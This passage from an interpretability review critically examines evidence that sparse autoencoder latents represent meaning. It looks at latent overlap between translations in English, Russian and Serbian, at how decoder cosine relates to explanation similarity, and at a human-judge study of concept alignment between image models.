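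### Length, constant latents and topic

A sentence and its translation tend to share other properties besides meaning, such as length, but length is unlikely to explain the overlap. Karne matched each unrelated sentence to within three words of the original's length. The Serbian sentences averaged 45 tokens in Cyrillic letters and 39.5 in Latin letters, but this difference accounted for only about 3% of the variance in overlap between the two scripts.

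Latents that are active on almost all text could explain the baseline but not the gap. Suppose that every text activates 22 latents, of which 5 are active on all text. Two unrelated texts then share 5 of the 39 latents active on either, an overlap of 0.13. Two translations that share 12 latents have an overlap of 12/32, or 0.38. Without the 5 constant latents, these values fall to 0 and 0.26, so the gap remains.

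Topic is harder to rule out because Karne did not match the unrelated sentences by topic, and the reported topic counts imply that about four in five random pairs have different topics. A latent for travel writing would therefore often be active on a sentence and its translation but not on the unrelated sentence. Such a latent is semantic in a broad sense, since it stays active under translation, but it does not represent the specific claim made in the sentence. Unlike an unrelated sentence, a translation also keeps the original's names and numbers.

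A stricter baseline would use sentences with the same topic and names but a different claim. Karne's instructions to the native speakers include an example, a faulty paraphrase that changes a committee's Tuesday vote to approve a budget into a vote to reject it. If a Russian translation of this paraphrase overlapped with the original English sentence as much as the correct translation did, the overlap would reflect the subject matter and not the claim. Neither study makes this comparison.

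### Which latents are shared

Even a high overlap does not show that any particular latent is semantic. If two translations share 12 latents and two unrelated sentences share 5, the overlap does not show which of the 12 depend on meaning. The shared latents can also vary from one sentence to the next.

Karne later analyzed individual latents in 300 English sentences and their Russian paraphrases. At layer 16, Karne counted 4,777 cases of a latent shared by a sentence and its paraphrase, or about 16 per sentence. A language model then sorted the latents' published labels, and classified the label as describing content in only 1,072 of these cases, or fewer than 4 per sentence. At layer 53, a sentence and its paraphrase shared about 10 latents on average, about 5 of which had content labels. Most of the rejected labels described surface properties such as script, formatting or specific tokens.

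At layer 16, most of the overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase came from latents that do not appear to represent content. Some of the latents' labels may be wrong, and the unrelated sentences probably shared many of the same latents. Even so, the overlap of 0.39 is not the share of latents that track meaning.

### Labels tested in a third language

Karne took automatically written labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents, and tested whether they still applied in other languages. The test used pairs of a latent and a sentence. The latent had to be active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and its label had to describe content. Karne then checked whether the latent was also active on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the share of pairs in which it was not:

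| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Karne emphasises the failures. At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrase. Part of this gap arises because Karne chose the latents using two texts closely related to the English paraphrase and the Russian original, but no Serbian text.

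The same numbers are also the best evidence in either study for individual semantic latents. At layer 53, latents chosen from English and Russian alone were active on 65 to 74% of the Serbian translations but on only 4 to 5% of unrelated Serbian sentences. A detector for an English or Russian word form could not produce this difference. But Serbian is closely related to Russian and has many similar words, so a language from another family would be a harder test.

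At layer 16, always-active latents may contribute to the result. About 22% of the selected pairs, or about 230, involved a latent that was also active on an unrelated English sentence. A single latent active on most of the 300 sentences could account for nearly all of these pairs. At layer 53, the share was 5.5%, though it was about 18% when Karne used labels written by Gemini instead of Claude.

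At layer 53, the latents missed the Cyrillic versions of the Serbian texts 1.35 times as often as the Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), a difference that cannot come from meaning. At layer 16 there was practically no difference. Karne suggests that latents work best on the forms of text that are most common in training. English is far more common on the web than Russian, and Russian far more common than Serbian, which people write online mostly in Latin letters. The latents missed less often in the more common languages, but three languages are too few to establish the cause.

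A miss does not always mean a label has failed. Karne examined 60 missed sentences and judged that in 92% of cases the label at least partly described the texts that most activated the latent. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the other cases, the latent had been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason the label does not cover. For example, a latent labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and the unclear demands of prisoners. Karne was the only judge and knew the layer and script of each case, so these percentages are rough.

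Other misses are clearer because the latent's label describes the sentence well. A latent at layer 16 labelled "Banking and financial institutions" was active on a sentence about the only bank on some islands when it was written in English, Russian or Serbian Cyrillic, but not when the Serbian was written in Latin letters.

These tests never change the meaning while keeping the words the same, so a latent that responds to a list of translations, such as "bank", "банк" and "banka", would pass even if it also responded to river banks. Serbian and Russian make this easy to check because "банка" means "bank" in Serbian and "jar" in Russian. A latent for financial institutions should be active on "банка" in a Serbian sentence about a loan, but not in a Russian sentence about jam.

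### Decoder cosine and similar explanations

Even if written explanations are uncertain evidence about one latent, they might still help to compare two. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* first measures how informative such explanations are. A language model saw the 20 passages that activated a latent most and wrote a sentence about it. It then had to rank three other passages, one each with high, medium and low activation. It got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that account for the most activity and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. The explanations clearly carry information, but an explanation that only named a few words could do well if those words also appeared in the new passages.

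The rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and explanation similarity, mentioned earlier, comes from the same paper. It covers 95,206 pairs of latents from 136 SAEs trained on several small language models. For each latent, a language model wrote an explanation from the texts that activated it most, and a second model turned the explanation into a vector. The similarity of two explanations is the cosine between their vectors. Within each SAE, the correlation had a median of about 0.43 and was positive in 130 of the 136.

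The relationship between decoder cosine and explanation similarity is consistent but moderate. If both are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.43 means that, of two randomly chosen pairs of latents, the pair with the higher decoder cosine also has the more similar explanations about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* calls decoder cosine a "defensible" proxy for semantic alignment. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose of finding duplicate latents across a large dictionary. But it is not enough to show that a latent tracks meaning, because the language model that writes the explanations can reuse words from the texts it is given. Two latents for the token "bank" are likely to have similar decoder directions, and both explanations will probably mention the word. Such pairs would contribute to the correlation as much as two latents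 for financial institutions would, so a dictionary with only lexical latents could produce the same result.

The main figures come from explanations based on eight tokens around the point of highest activation, so the language model often had little more than a phrase to describe. Windows of up to 64 tokens gave a similar trend, but a longer passage can still contain the same key word. A better test would compare only pairs whose top texts have few words in common. If decoder cosine still predicted similar explanations, shared words could not be the main reason for the trend.

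Explanations also describe what activates a latent, which its decoder direction does not determine. In the paper's example, from an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessive forms such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but of the 366 tokens that activated at least one of them, only 7 activated both. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the score of the same test word, "aim", by a similar amount. An accurate explanation of what activates each latent would therefore not reveal that their effects are similar.

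There are other such pairs. Among pairs of latents with closely aligned decoder directions, an average of 21.5% per SAE had latents that were active at mostly different positions. In another 15.3%, one latent's active positions were mostly within the other's.

### Can people recognise the match?

Human judges offer a check that does not depend on a language model's explanations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of image models that used human judges. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each model and added terms to the training loss that encourage a latent in one SAE to correspond to a particular latent in the other.

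The SAEs of two models can agree in two ways. Translation is good if encoding an image with the first model's SAE and decoding the result with the second's gives the second model's activation. Concept consistency is good if corresponding latents are active on the same images. SAEs trained for translation scored 0.73 on translation but only 0.22 on consistency, while those trained for consistency scored 0.14 on translation and 0.60 on consistency. Two SAEs can therefore agree well on whole activations even though their individual latents do not correspond. Similarly, a high overlap between sets does not identify the latents responsible.

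In the human study, participants saw the images that most strongly activated a latent in one model. They then chose between two other sets of images, one of which belonged to the corresponding latent in the second model. Dhimoila and colleagues compared latents with high and low alignment scores, which average translation and concept consistency. A control group came from SAEs trained without an alignment term.

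The odds of choosing the right set were 1.50 times as high for well-aligned latents as for poorly aligned ones, and 2.75 times as high as for the control. Both differences were statistically reliable. For example, if participants chose correctly 50% of the time in the control, as they would by guessing, these odds ratios would imply about 65% for poorly aligned latents and 73% for well-aligned ones.

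The result shows that the alignment score captures something people can see, though not necessarily the intended concept. For example, participants could match two sets of tennis pictures by the colour of the court. Identifying a concept would require pictures that separate it from its usual surroundings, like the edited images Klotz and colleagues used.

With texts, shared words would make matching even easier. A reader could pair two sets of sentences because both contain "bank", without considering what they are about. A study with bilingual readers could avoid this by showing one set in English and the other in Serbian, and including a wrong set on the same topic.
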